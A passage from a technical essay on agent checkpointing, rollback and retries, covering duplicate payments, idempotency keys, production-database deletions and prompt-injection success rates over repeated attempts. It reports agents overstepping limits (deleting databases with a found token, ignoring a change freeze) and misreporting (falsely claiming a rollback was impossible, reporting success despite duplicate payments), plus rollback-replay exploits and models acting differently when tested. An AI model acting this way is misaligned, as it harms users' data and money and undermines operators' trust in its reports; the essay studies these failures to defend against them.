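Rejected text can still affect a model's decisions after the conversation has been rolled back correctly. Zhang and Yang used LangGraph's own rollback function with five of the models and confirmed that it had removed the rejected text from LangGraph's records, yet 25 of 45 decisions still changed. LangGraph does not guarantee that the server's cache will be restored, and the server receives no signal that the application has rolled back. Instructing the models to distrust rejected content only reduced the errors to 14 of 45, presumably because nothing in the cache marks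 the content as rejected. Rebuilding the cache, cutting it back to the checkpoint, and restoring a saved copy of it each worked every time.

The problem arises only if an application keeps using the old session's cache. Popular server software such as vLLM looks up cached data by the exact text in each request, so text that the application has deleted has no further effect. Zhang and Yang could not determine what commercial providers do internally. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness log a cache identifier at every rollback, or note that the server does not expose one, so an auditor can check whether the rollback was complete.

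### Restoring more of the state

Three recent systems are designed to close some of these gaps. *AgentRewind* saves the context and the project files together each time the model produces an output. The agent decides when to go back and how far, and it writes a note about the failed attempt that it keeps after the rewind. The harness fills in the earlier steps from its log without running them again, so the rewind does not repeat their external effects.

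On 82 engineering tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 87.8% of the time with this system, 78.0% when it started each attempt from scratch with notes on earlier failures, and 62.2% when it had to carry on without rewinding. Restoring the context but not the files gave 43.9%, worse than never rewinding, because the agent then had a conversation from one moment and files from another. Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9%, and restoring both without the note gave 51.2%.

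One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. An agent had repaired a software library but then ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six deliberately damaged test files. When the agent carried on from there, it could not recreate the original files exactly. Starting again restored the files but erased the repairs, and the agent failed to finish the task in 26 restarts. With *AgentRewind*, the agent returned to just before the mistake, kept the repairs and finished the task.

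The tasks suited the method because many of them included operations that ordinary tools cannot undo, and after each failed submission a checking program told the agent which requirement it had missed. On Terminal-Bench, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. The system restores only the project folder, leaving programs and network services as they are, and it skips files in that folder that hold passwords and other secrets.

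*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) restores running programs as well as files. Restoring only the files leaves a running program with data in memory from file contents that no longer exist, while restoring only the program leaves it with files that have changed since its state was saved. A snapshot of a whole virtual machine keeps the two consistent but takes time. In the paper's tests, E2B took an average of 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore. Saving and restoring together took up about 40% of the running time of agents that often went back to try another approach.

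Most of that work is unnecessary, because a typical step changed about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes. It freezes the current layer of files and adds a new one on top, and it keeps a frozen copy of the program so that it can quickly start another from it. Saving takes 10.83 milliseconds and happens while the agent is waiting for the model. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds. Dong and colleagues designed it mainly for search and training, where agents constantly return to earlier states. Fast checkpoints also help with errors, because they make it practical to save after every step, so a rollback loses less good work.

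Crab reduces the overhead by saving less often. After each turn, it checks whether the agent has made lasting changes to files or running programs. More than 75% of turns make none. The harness cannot detect lasting changes from the agent's commands alone, because a command to run a script looks the same whether the script prints a line of text or starts a server.

Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, tested recovery by crashing agents once at a random point in tasks the agents could otherwise complete. On Terminal-Bench, restoring only the conversation gave correct results in 8% to 13% of tasks. Restoring the files too raised this to between 28% and 42%, and the paper's system, also called Crab, reached 100%. Crab's runs took at most 1.9% longer than runs without a crash. Saving everything after every turn made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared one computer.

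These runs replayed recorded model outputs, so the agents could not notice missing state and repair it. In an earlier trial of 50 tasks with a live model, 28% succeeded when only the conversation was restored, and 34% when the files were restored too. The live model's ability to improvise therefore did not make up for the missing programs.

The 100% refers to the state inside the sandbox. Crab logs each command it receives from an agent outside the sandbox. If a crash interrupts a command, Crab restores the last checkpoint and issues the command again. This is safe for work inside the sandbox because the restore removes anything the first attempt did there, but it can't undo a payment, which could then go out twice.

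## Actions that a rollback cannot undo

The double payment that Crab could cause is a new case of the *output commit problem*, long familiar to engineers who design systems to survive crashes. The solution used in conventional software works fairly well, but it is less dependable when a model writes the requests.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how someone could exploit a rollback to get paid more than once. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank transfers the money. The agent then contacts another service, run by Bob, to confirm the receipt, and the service returns a garbled response that crashes the agent. The harness automatically restores the last checkpoint from before the transfer. Nothing in the restored context mentions a payment, so the agent sends $500 again with a new reference number. The bank's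 records show two ordinary transfers, and Bob can crash the agent again to get a third.

### Why a reference number may not help

The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, a unique reference that the sender attaches to one intended action. The service records each key it has processed. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) summarizes the payment company Stripe's rules. When a key arrives again, Stripe returns the result of the original charge if the request details are the same and rejects the request if they have changed. A sender whose connection drops can therefore resend the same request until it gets a response, and the customer pays only once.

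In Bob's case, the agent generated its key after the checkpoint, so the rollback erased it. Zheng and colleagues reproduced this using Claude Code with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that filtered out payments with repeated references. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. With so few trials, the true rate of double payment after a restore could be as low as about 70%, and they tested only one model.

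The comparison also doesn't fully establish the cause of the duplicate payments. Zheng and colleagues attribute them to the model writing each request anew, and note that hardware rounding can change its output even with random sampling turned off. But a conventional program that picked a random reference after its last checkpoint would also have paid twice. Careful developers avoid this by generating the key early and saving it. A harness can do the same for an agent by creating the key before the checkpoint and attaching it to every attempt, whatever reference the model writes.

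Models usually reuse a key that is still in their transcript. Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs with simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets. In one set of runs, every action that could cause a duplicate accepted a key, and requests that timed out still went through after a delay. The agents resent 490 such requests. In 432 cases they reused the original key, and none of these produced a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% of those led to duplicates. In the other two cases the agent made up a new key, and the action happened twice. These agents still had their transcripts, which a rollback would have removed.

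Other text in the context can confuse a model about which key to use. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave three OpenAI models a timed-out request, its valid key and a clear statement of the service's rules. Two of the models always retried with the right key. The third, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in all 40 trials when it saw only that key, but in just 10 of 40 when the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key". It used the invalid key in 11 of those trials and left the task unresolved in the other 19. When the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", the model chose correctly 39 times. Even the right key would not have protected an operator who restored a week-old checkpoint, because the service in this scenario kept keys for only 24 hours.

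The service that receives a retry can also mishandle it. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) reports a flaw in a system that decides whether agents' actions are allowed and records each decision. The system saved the record first and marked the request's key as complete in a separate step. If an error occurred between the two steps, the system released the key and treated the retry as a new request. The researchers found the flaw by reading the code. They did not observe a duplicate, although a crash of the kind that could cause one occurred once in their tests. Saving the record and marking the key as complete in a single step would fix the flaw.

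### Checking before trying again

An agent unsure whether a payment went through could ask the bank. Li found that leading models usually do this after a timeout. When the payment had gone through and only the bank's reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the payment in 0.5% of runs. But when the original request was still on its way, they found no payment and sent another, causing a duplicate in 56% of runs.

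Li proves that better judgement cannot solve this. Suppose a request times out and the service accepts no idempotency key. The request may have failed for good, or it may take effect after a long delay. An agent that is sure to finish the job in the first case must eventually send the request again. If the delay in the second case is long enough, the agent will have seen exactly the same things by then, so it will send the request again and the action will happen twice.

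The agent can avoid this by waiting if it knows how long a request can take. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds before checking completed each action exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs, and the average task took about 50 minutes. When the harness attached a key to every action, the success rate was 94% and the average task took a minute and a half.

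Services commonly accept keys for only a few actions. Li also compared such services with otherwise identical ones that accept keys for every action where a repeat would matter. The table shows how often four models caused a duplicate.

| What went wrong | Keys for a few actions | Keys throughout |
|---|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the request timed out | 9% | 4% |
| The action took effect, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
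| The request timed out and took effect later | 61% | 9% |
| A batch of actions stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered one request twice | 74% | 7% |

In the last case, the agent receives an ordinary confirmation and has no reason to check anything, so only a key on the first request can help. A restored agent similarly has no reason to check, because the rollback removed any record of a timeout or error. It will check with the bank only if the harness or its instructions require this before every payment. The agent's own report is also of little use to an operator, since the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

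Li caused these faults deliberately. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) looked for harm after failures that arose naturally in recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The agents there write short programs that make several changes in a row, such as adding a product to a cart and then placing an order. If the program fails partway through, the earlier changes remain, and the agent usually rewrites the program and runs it again. Trofimov and Novikov sampled 200 such failures and confirmed from the database that 145 had left changes behind. They could judge the outcome in 143 of these, and in 30 the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. Weighted to represent the whole collection, the rate is about 25%, with a margin of error from 16% to 34%.

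Twenty of the 30 confirmed cases were duplicates. In four the agent deleted something it should have left alone, and in six it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The agents made these errors with their transcripts intact, since no rollback was involved. But most of the runs used older models or a small open-weight one, only nine of the 200 runs used models from 2026, and nearly all the confirmed cases came from a shopping app. The rate for a current agent that pays invoices could be quite different.

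### Recording first or paying first

The problem in Bob's case is the gap between making the payment and recording it. A developer might try to close this gap by having the agent record the payment first. Wu and colleagues tested this on 96 workflows, of which 30 made payments, 31 sent messages and 35 created or changed resources such as servers. They built each workflow with the record first and with the action first, made it fail between the two steps, and restored the latest checkpoint. They counted the recovery as a failure if the agent repeated an action that had taken effect or skipped one that hadn't.

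When the agent acted first and recorded afterwards, 90 of the 96 failed. When it recorded first, 93 failed. The results were almost the same for payments, messages and resources. These figures show that neither order is safe, but not how often such failures occur in practice, because every run included a failure at the worst possible moment.

The order still affects which mistake the agent might make. An agent that pays a supplier before recording the payment may pay twice, while one that records it first may not pay at all. A missed payment is usually the less harmful mistake, because the supplier will probably send a reminder. For an urgent warning to a customer, sending two is better than sending none.

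A harness can also record the intention before an action and the result afterwards. If an intention has no recorded result, the action's outcome is unknown. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists three acceptable responses to a crash between the two records. The restarted agent can return a result it recorded earlier, bring the outside service to the intended state without repeating the effect, or stop and report that the outcome is unknown. It should never assume success or failure. The book recommends testing this by killing the agent just after its most dangerous action succeeds, before it records the result.

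*Nexus* (2026) reports such a test, in which an agent had to complete six stages of a job through an outside service. The researchers stopped the agent just after the service had completed the third stage. Without a log, the restarted agent repeated 18 stages over six runs, or three per run. With a guard that suspended uncertain work, the job stayed paused until a person intervened, because the guard had no way to determine whether the third stage had taken effect. The agent could continue without duplicating work only if the outside service recognized the repeated request.

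A duplicate action may also be missing from the agent system's own records. In one experiment in *Resume Means Resume* (2026), two processes resumed the same work at once and both carried out its action. The outside service's ledger showed both actions, but the agent system's saved state contained only one. An operator who wants to know whether the invoice agent has paid twice therefore has to check the bank statement.

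### What each remedy needs from the service

Trofimov and Novikov (2026) argue in their survey of these failures, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, that an agent's developer can rarely prevent them alone. Most remedies require cooperation from the service's operator, such as a bank or an airline.

An *effect log* requires the least. Zheng and colleagues propose a program that sits between the agent and its tools and records every irreversible action in a log stored outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log. If a payment differs from an earlier one only in its reference, the program returns the bank's original answer without contacting the bank. If the recipient has changed, the program blocks the payment until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. The program would have stopped Bob, because the bank had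 confirmed the first transfer before the crash, so the confirmation would have been in the log.

But Zheng and colleagues have not built this program, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or that an attacker could fool it. The log also can't show whether a payment went through if the bank's answer never arrived. To resolve that, the bank has to accept a key or let the agent look up the payment. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend using the service's own identifiers where they exist and otherwise including a marker in the action that the agent can search for later. They also recommend that the agent treat a saved receipt as a hint and check it against the service.

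Comparing requests by content is also difficult because two identical requests can both be legitimate. Trofimov and Novikov calculated what would have happened if the harness had blocked every exact or near repeat of an earlier successful action. It would have blocked all the harmful changes in 14 to 18 of their 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly it compared actions. But among all the confirmed failures, it would also have blocked changes that the task required in 30 cases. For example, an agent that has emptied a shopping cart may need to add the same product again. The invoice agent would have this problem if the cleaning firm charged the same amount every month. A key based on the invoice number would distinguish the bills, provided the agent reads the number correctly.

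*Staging* means holding an action back until the rest of the work has succeeded. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues stage every effect that their system can delay and try to reverse the others if the work fails. An agent can keep an email as a draft on its own, but it can stage a hotel booking only if the hotel offers a temporary hold.

Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, and together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. It could have avoided the loss by asking for prices before booking anything.

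An agent can't stage an action when its next step depends on how somebody reacts. In a negotiation, for example, it has to make an offer to get an answer. Staging also can't make several irreversible actions happen at the same instant. If the agent crashes after releasing the first of two payments, the second remains unsent. To prevent this, both banks would have to let the agent prepare the payments and then confirm them together.

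A *compensating action*, such as a refund, reverses the effect of an earlier action. The service must offer one and be able to confirm that the original action took effect, since refunding a payment that never went through is a new error. A reversal can also come too late, as when the agent withdraws an offer after a supplier has started work on it. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it, because the customer paid twice for a time.

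Agents can also do damage while cleaning up. In three of the AppWorld recoveries, the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run began. An agent that repairs its own mistakes therefore needs a list of what it changed, and even then it should not assume that it may delete everything on the list.

*Delayed deletion* depends entirely on the service and requires nothing from the agent. When the provider receives a deletion request, it hides the data and erases them only after a fixed period, during which the owner can cancel the deletion. The delay works even if the agent was wrong about what it was deleting. But it protects only against deletion, and only if every way of deleting the data has the same delay.

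Actions that these methods don't cover are left to *human approval*. In Li's tests, agents could ask a simulated operator who knew what had really happened. When a service offered no way to check an earlier action, the leading models asked the operator in 87% of runs and caused duplicates in 13%. When they could check for themselves, they caused duplicates in about 30%, because they trusted checks that missed delayed actions. A real manager would have to call the bank to find out whether the payment had gone through. People also don't catch everything, as the low refusal rate among Anthropic's testers showed.

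A rollback can also restore an approval that has already been used. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who gets a manager's approval to have an agent delete one customer's data. The approval is a single-use digital token. After the deletion, the employee rolls the agent back to just after it received the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data. In the experiment, a service that checked only whether the token was genuine accepted it in both of two attempts, while a service that kept a list of used tokens rejected every attempt. This shows that the attack is possible, but two attempts are too few to show how often it would work elsewhere. The remedy again depends on the service, which must record the approvals it has accepted. It should also tie each approval to a particular action, so that permission to delete one customer's data can't be used to delete another's.

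Wu and colleagues triggered two payments with one approval in LangGraph, without any employee's involvement. Their workflow paid an invoice and fetched the receipt in the same step, and LangGraph saves only when a step is complete. An attacker who controlled the receipt service made it fail after the payment, so the restored agent still had a valid approval and a record of the invoice as unpaid, and it paid again. A checkpoint between the payment and the receipt would have stopped this attack, but a crash after the payment and just before that checkpoint would still lead to a second payment.

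Agents often can't find out which of these protections a service offers. Many connect to services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing tools to AI models. Providers can use it to label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with the outside world. These labels are optional and nobody enforces them, and none of them can tell an agent whether a service has a way to look up results, a refund procedure or a temporary hold.

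Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools in July 2026. Of these tools, 26% had no labels, and the share rose to 47% without one publisher that had supplied nearly half the tools. Only 13% had a usable label for whether the tool was destructive. The researchers did not run the tools, and some may be safer than their descriptions suggest. A developer who wants to rely on keys or refunds still has to read each tool's documentation.

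### Three incidents

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running a Claude model, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had been working on something else. According to the hosting company, Railway, whose account Abdelwahab gives in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token in a file on the user's computer and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, which was more than the work required.

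Railway's website gave users 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion, but the API that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. The same request also deleted the volume's backups, or at least made them look unavailable to the customer. At first, Railway seemed unable to recover the database or the backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway then restored the data, apparently in full.

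Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, and the customer's token could not delete those. The company has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and delayed the deletion of backups too. These delays protect a customer against the same request, but not against a command that empties a database and leaves its volume in place, because Railway then has no volume deletion to delay. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer asked for the same kind of rescue after such a command. The customer was told that the case was very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume through Railway's API, where the company's safeguards apply.

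In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit's agent to build an app when it deleted the production database, even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Accounts differ on how he recovered the data. Lemkin later wrote that "the rollback did work", in posts that LatestLY reproduces, while Fortune (2025) reports that he did so manually. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes.

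The agent had no special knowledge of Replit's backups and stated a guess as fact. If Lemkin had accepted its answer, the data might have stayed lost even though a good copy existed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate the databases used for development from those used by customers, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation matters most here because an agent working on a development copy can delete it without affecting anyone else.

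The facts of the third case are in dispute. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. According to The Standard's summary, engineers had let Kiro make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that the Financial Times relied on four people familiar with the matter and that the outage mainly affected China.

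Amazon replied that user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", caused the December outage, and that any developer tool could have led to the same problem. It said the outage interrupted one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also rejected the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected its cloud business. Amazon did not deny in its reply that Kiro deleted an environment.

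In both accounts, the agent or its user could do more than anyone had intended, which is what matters for recovery. Gizmodo reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but that the engineer had broader permissions than usual. Amazon blames a misconfigured role and has since required a second person's review for access to production systems. None of these reports mentions lost data. Amazon apparently rebuilt what was gone and lost only the time this took.

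### Keeping restore points out of the agent's reach

The three incidents had similar causes, but their outcomes depended on whether a good copy existed that the agent could not destroy. PocketOS had some backups that the agent could delete and some that it could not, and only those it could not delete were certain to survive. Restore points should therefore be outside the agent's permissions. A credential that can delete the data should not also be able to delete the last copy or shorten the provider's retention period.

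An agent can use credentials it finds as well as those its operator gives it. The PocketOS agent, for example, found a Railway token that nobody had given it. Keeping backups in a separate account gives little protection if the password is in a file on the agent's computer. The hidden repositories in which Hermes and Cline keep their checkpoints protect well against a bad edit, but an agent whose commands run with the user's full permissions may be able to delete those repositories along with the project.

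A person also has to be able to find and use the copy without the agent's help. Lemkin needed to know that Replit offered a rollback, and PocketOS needed Railway's staff to look for a copy that the dashboard did not show. An operator can test this by restoring a backup before anything goes wrong.

An agent that can't touch its backups can't restore from them either, so a person may have to carry out each restore, and routine mistakes take longer to fix. A developer can keep both quick checkpoints for everyday errors and protected backups for the rest. Neither helps with a payment, because there is no earlier copy to restore. The equivalent protection for payments is a limit that the bank enforces and the agent has no permission to change, such as a maximum daily amount or a list of approved recipients.

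## What repeated attempts do to the odds

A daily limit on payments caps the cost of one bad run, but an operator who can reset an agent may run it many times. Each run is another chance for the work to succeed and another chance for something to go wrong. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, and

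pass^k = pᵏ is the chance of success in all *k*.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. A programmer who asks for ten versions of a function, tests them and keeps one cares about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A company whose agent pays eight invoices needs every payment to be correct, so it should care about pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

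An agent that retries a task is safe only if none of its attempts does harm, including the failed ones that people forget about once a later one succeeds. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of doing harm, 100 attempts have a 39% chance of doing harm at least once.

This makes retries most dangerous on tasks the agent is bad at. Suppose an operator reruns a task until it either succeeds or does harm, and the chance of harm is again 0.5% per attempt. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, harm comes first in about one case in 180. If it succeeds only 5% of the time, harm comes first in one case in 11.

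Estimating these chances accurately takes many runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard method for pass@k, which is to take every set of *k* runs from those observed and calculate the share with at least one success. *AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing agents that look up information, uses the equivalent for pass^k. In its example, an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Only one of the 45 possible sets of eight trials contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* presents as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row 17% of the time. The method is correct on average over many evaluations, but with ten trials it can only estimate pass^8 as 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%.

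### Repeating a check until it passes

Many harnesses test an agent's work before accepting it. Suppose a test is partly random and catches a certain defect 80% of the time, so a single run misses it 20% of the time. If the harness reruns the test after each failure and accepts any pass, the defect gets through 49% of the time with up to three tries and 89% of the time with up to ten. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a harness retries a failed test as it would a dropped connection.

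Being stricter would help, but it would also reject more sound work if the test sometimes fails such work. The table assumes that the test fails sound work 10% of the time.

| Rule | Defective work accepted | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 20% | 10% |
| Any pass in three runs | 49% | 0.1% |
| At least two passes in three | 10% | 3% |
| Three passes in three | 0.8% | 27% |

The majority rule does better than a single run on both counts. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for a strict majority of independent checks on the same item. However, the harness must fix the number of runs beforehand. If it stops as soon as it gets a result it can accept, the odds are again those in the second row.

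If a test is reliable enough to run once, the harness can accept the first result. It ties that result to the exact version of the work and does not test that version again, so the agent has to change something before the next test. But if a test never finished, perhaps because a server timed out, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording the run as "indeterminate" and repeating it, with a new number for each attempt. The record then shows how many attempts a pass required, and a test that often needs several should itself be repaired.

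Requiring a change doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent that submits ten different defective versions, each tested once, still has an 89% chance of getting one accepted. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* treats repeated sampling of new answers as search, and its result on majorities does not cover search. The harness therefore has to count versions as well as test runs, and call a person after a few failures. It also has to keep the count outside the recovery boundary, so that a rollback doesn't erase the record of earlier failed tests.

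People can also get the result they want by deciding what counts as good enough after running an evaluation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before any runs, and reporting recurring failures along with the frequency and severity of errors.

### When the next attempt fails in the same way

The calculations so far assume that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. Two agents could both succeed on 90% of attempts across a set of tasks but fail in different ways. One fails at random, so a second try at a failed task usually works. The other fails every time on the same tenth of the tasks, so retrying gains nothing. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates the two cases by running each task several times and sorting the tasks by whether an agent solves them consistently, inconsistently or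 never. A plain retry helps mainly with the inconsistent group.

Recent results include both patterns. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of a set of multi-stage analytical tasks, in groups labelled go, divert and stop. On the divert tasks, 11 of 13 agents never solved the same task all three times, and the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so on 11% of them. The failures recurred when the agents tried the same tasks again. On the stop tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 equalled its pass^3, so it solved each task either every time or never. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on the stop tasks and steadier on the go tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 was the other way round, so a company can't assume that an agent's consistency on one kind of work carries over to another.

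Agents can also reach the same result through different actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures the consistency of an agent's actions and costs separately from that of its outcomes. An auditor who has inspected one successful run may not have seen the actions the agent will take in the next one.

Correlation also limits how much repeated checking helps. If a test misses 20% of defects because it never checks for them, the same 20% get through after one run or a hundred, whichever rule the harness applies. Using a second model as the checker helps only if its blind spots differ from the first model's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a method for using AI agents in economic theory, warns that if the agent proposing a proof and the agent checking it share a flawed lemma, the flaw would go undetected.

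A retry can even make things worse by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) works out when to retry answers that a detector has flagged as suspect. Let π be the share of flagged answers that really are wrong, R the share of those that a retry corrects, and D the share of the correct ones that a retry spoils. Retrying pays only if

π × R > (1 − π) × D

Suppose the detector flags 100 answers, 60 of them wrong. If a retry corrects 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 30% of the correct ones, it gains 12 correct answers and loses 12. In the paper's test of 1,319 questions, the model answered 27.8% correctly at the first attempt. The best of several retry policies raised this to 29.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model was weak, and a stronger one might correct more answers and spoil fewer.

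A retry may also duplicate a payment or another outside action. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), most of the improvement came from checking first, not from the retries.

If a task fails the same way twice, the operator should change something, such as the instructions, the available information or the model, before a third attempt. Restoring an earlier state would not have been enough in most of the failures that Wang and colleagues examined.

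### Attackers can retry too

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. If the agent starts each session with no record of earlier ones, it cannot recognize a repeat attacker, while the attacker remembers what failed. A customer service employee would become suspicious after 50 strange emails from the same address, but an agent that forgets each email will not, so something outside the agent has to count them.

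Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how an attacker's chances of success grow with the number of attempts. The figures below come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The tests ran with Anthropic's standard filters but without its specific protections against injection.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
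| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The most robust model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

These models improve a great deal on earlier ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's attack success rates on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that attacks on an agent operating a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. The tests differ, so the numbers don't form a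 single trend.

Attempts are far from independent. If they were, a 4.7% success rate per attempt on Opus 4.5 would have produced at least one success in 100 attempts 99% of the time, but the observed figure was 63%. Some situations are much easier to attack than others, and retrying helps the attacker little in the hardest ones. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 with an attacker that refines its attempts show this more clearly. The last column below is a calculation of how many scenarios would have had at least one success if every attempt had been equally likely to work.

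| Test of Opus 5 (with reasoning on) | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Scenarios with a success | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, with injection filter | 200 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 22 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, with filter | 200 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 4 |

All five successes in the computer-use test were in the same scenario. If successes had been spread randomly across scenarios, the chance of this would have been about one in 38,000. The 0.18% figure is therefore misleading for an operator, as most deployments may be safer than it suggests and a few may be much less safe.

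The filter cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt from 91% to 18%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. A defence that blocks four attempts in five does little to stop someone who can make 200. Stopping the attacker after the third failure would help more.

There is reason for some caution about the coding results. Anthropic's security filters passed many of the requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the figures reflect the product more than the model. Gray Swan had also trained the attacker on the test scenarios. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. However, an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes instead of targeting the same agent repeatedly.

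When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies in the first half of 2026, only Anthropic's gave prompt injection success rates for several numbers of attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.

Even a long run of failed attacks is limited evidence of safety. The software developer Willison (2026) discusses a case in which 6,000 injection attempts failed, but still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but only for attacks of the same kind. Changing the method of attack can also change how fast the odds of success grow with repeated attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*,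 found that success at getting forbidden answers grew slowly with the number of samples, as a polynomial, but that adding an injection could make the growth exponential.

### Running the same moment many times

Testers can use the same fresh start. When an agent with accumulating memory pays a forged invoice, they have only one history, so they can't tell whether the agent was unlucky or would pay it nine times in ten. If they have a checkpoint from before the payment, they can rerun the agent from there as many times as they like and see how often it pays. Wu and colleagues note that a single E2B snapshot can start many sandboxes, so the runs can happen in parallel.

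Testers need many runs because the misbehaviour they are looking for is often rare. If an agent does something harmful in 2% of runs, a single replay will look fine 98% of the time, and testers need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, they need about 600 runs without an incident. Getting that evidence from live work would mean having the agent process 600 real invoices and losing money whenever it failed.

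Developers can do this before releasing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with the company's internal Codex traffic. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks, and Astra produced roughly half as many high-severity flags as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of that size, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks should appear about five times.

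Replay also helps to find the cause of a failure. *AgentWorld* takes a finished run, starts many new runs from each of its checkpoints, and estimates the chance of reaching the goal from each one. If the chance falls from 90% to 30% between two checkpoints, whatever happened between them is worth examining. Investigators might find that the invoice agent pays the forger in 2% of runs that start before it reads the forged email and in 70% of runs that start after it has saved the false account number. They could then restore the later checkpoint, correct only the number in the notes, and start new runs from it. If the rate drops back to 2%, the note was the cause, but if it stays high, something else in the context is misleading the agent.

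This requires simulating the bank and the suppliers, and the simulation may leave out the detail that caused the trouble. The model may also recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic screened Fable 5.1's training for cases where the model mentioned being graded, because such a model may behave differently when it believes nobody is checking.

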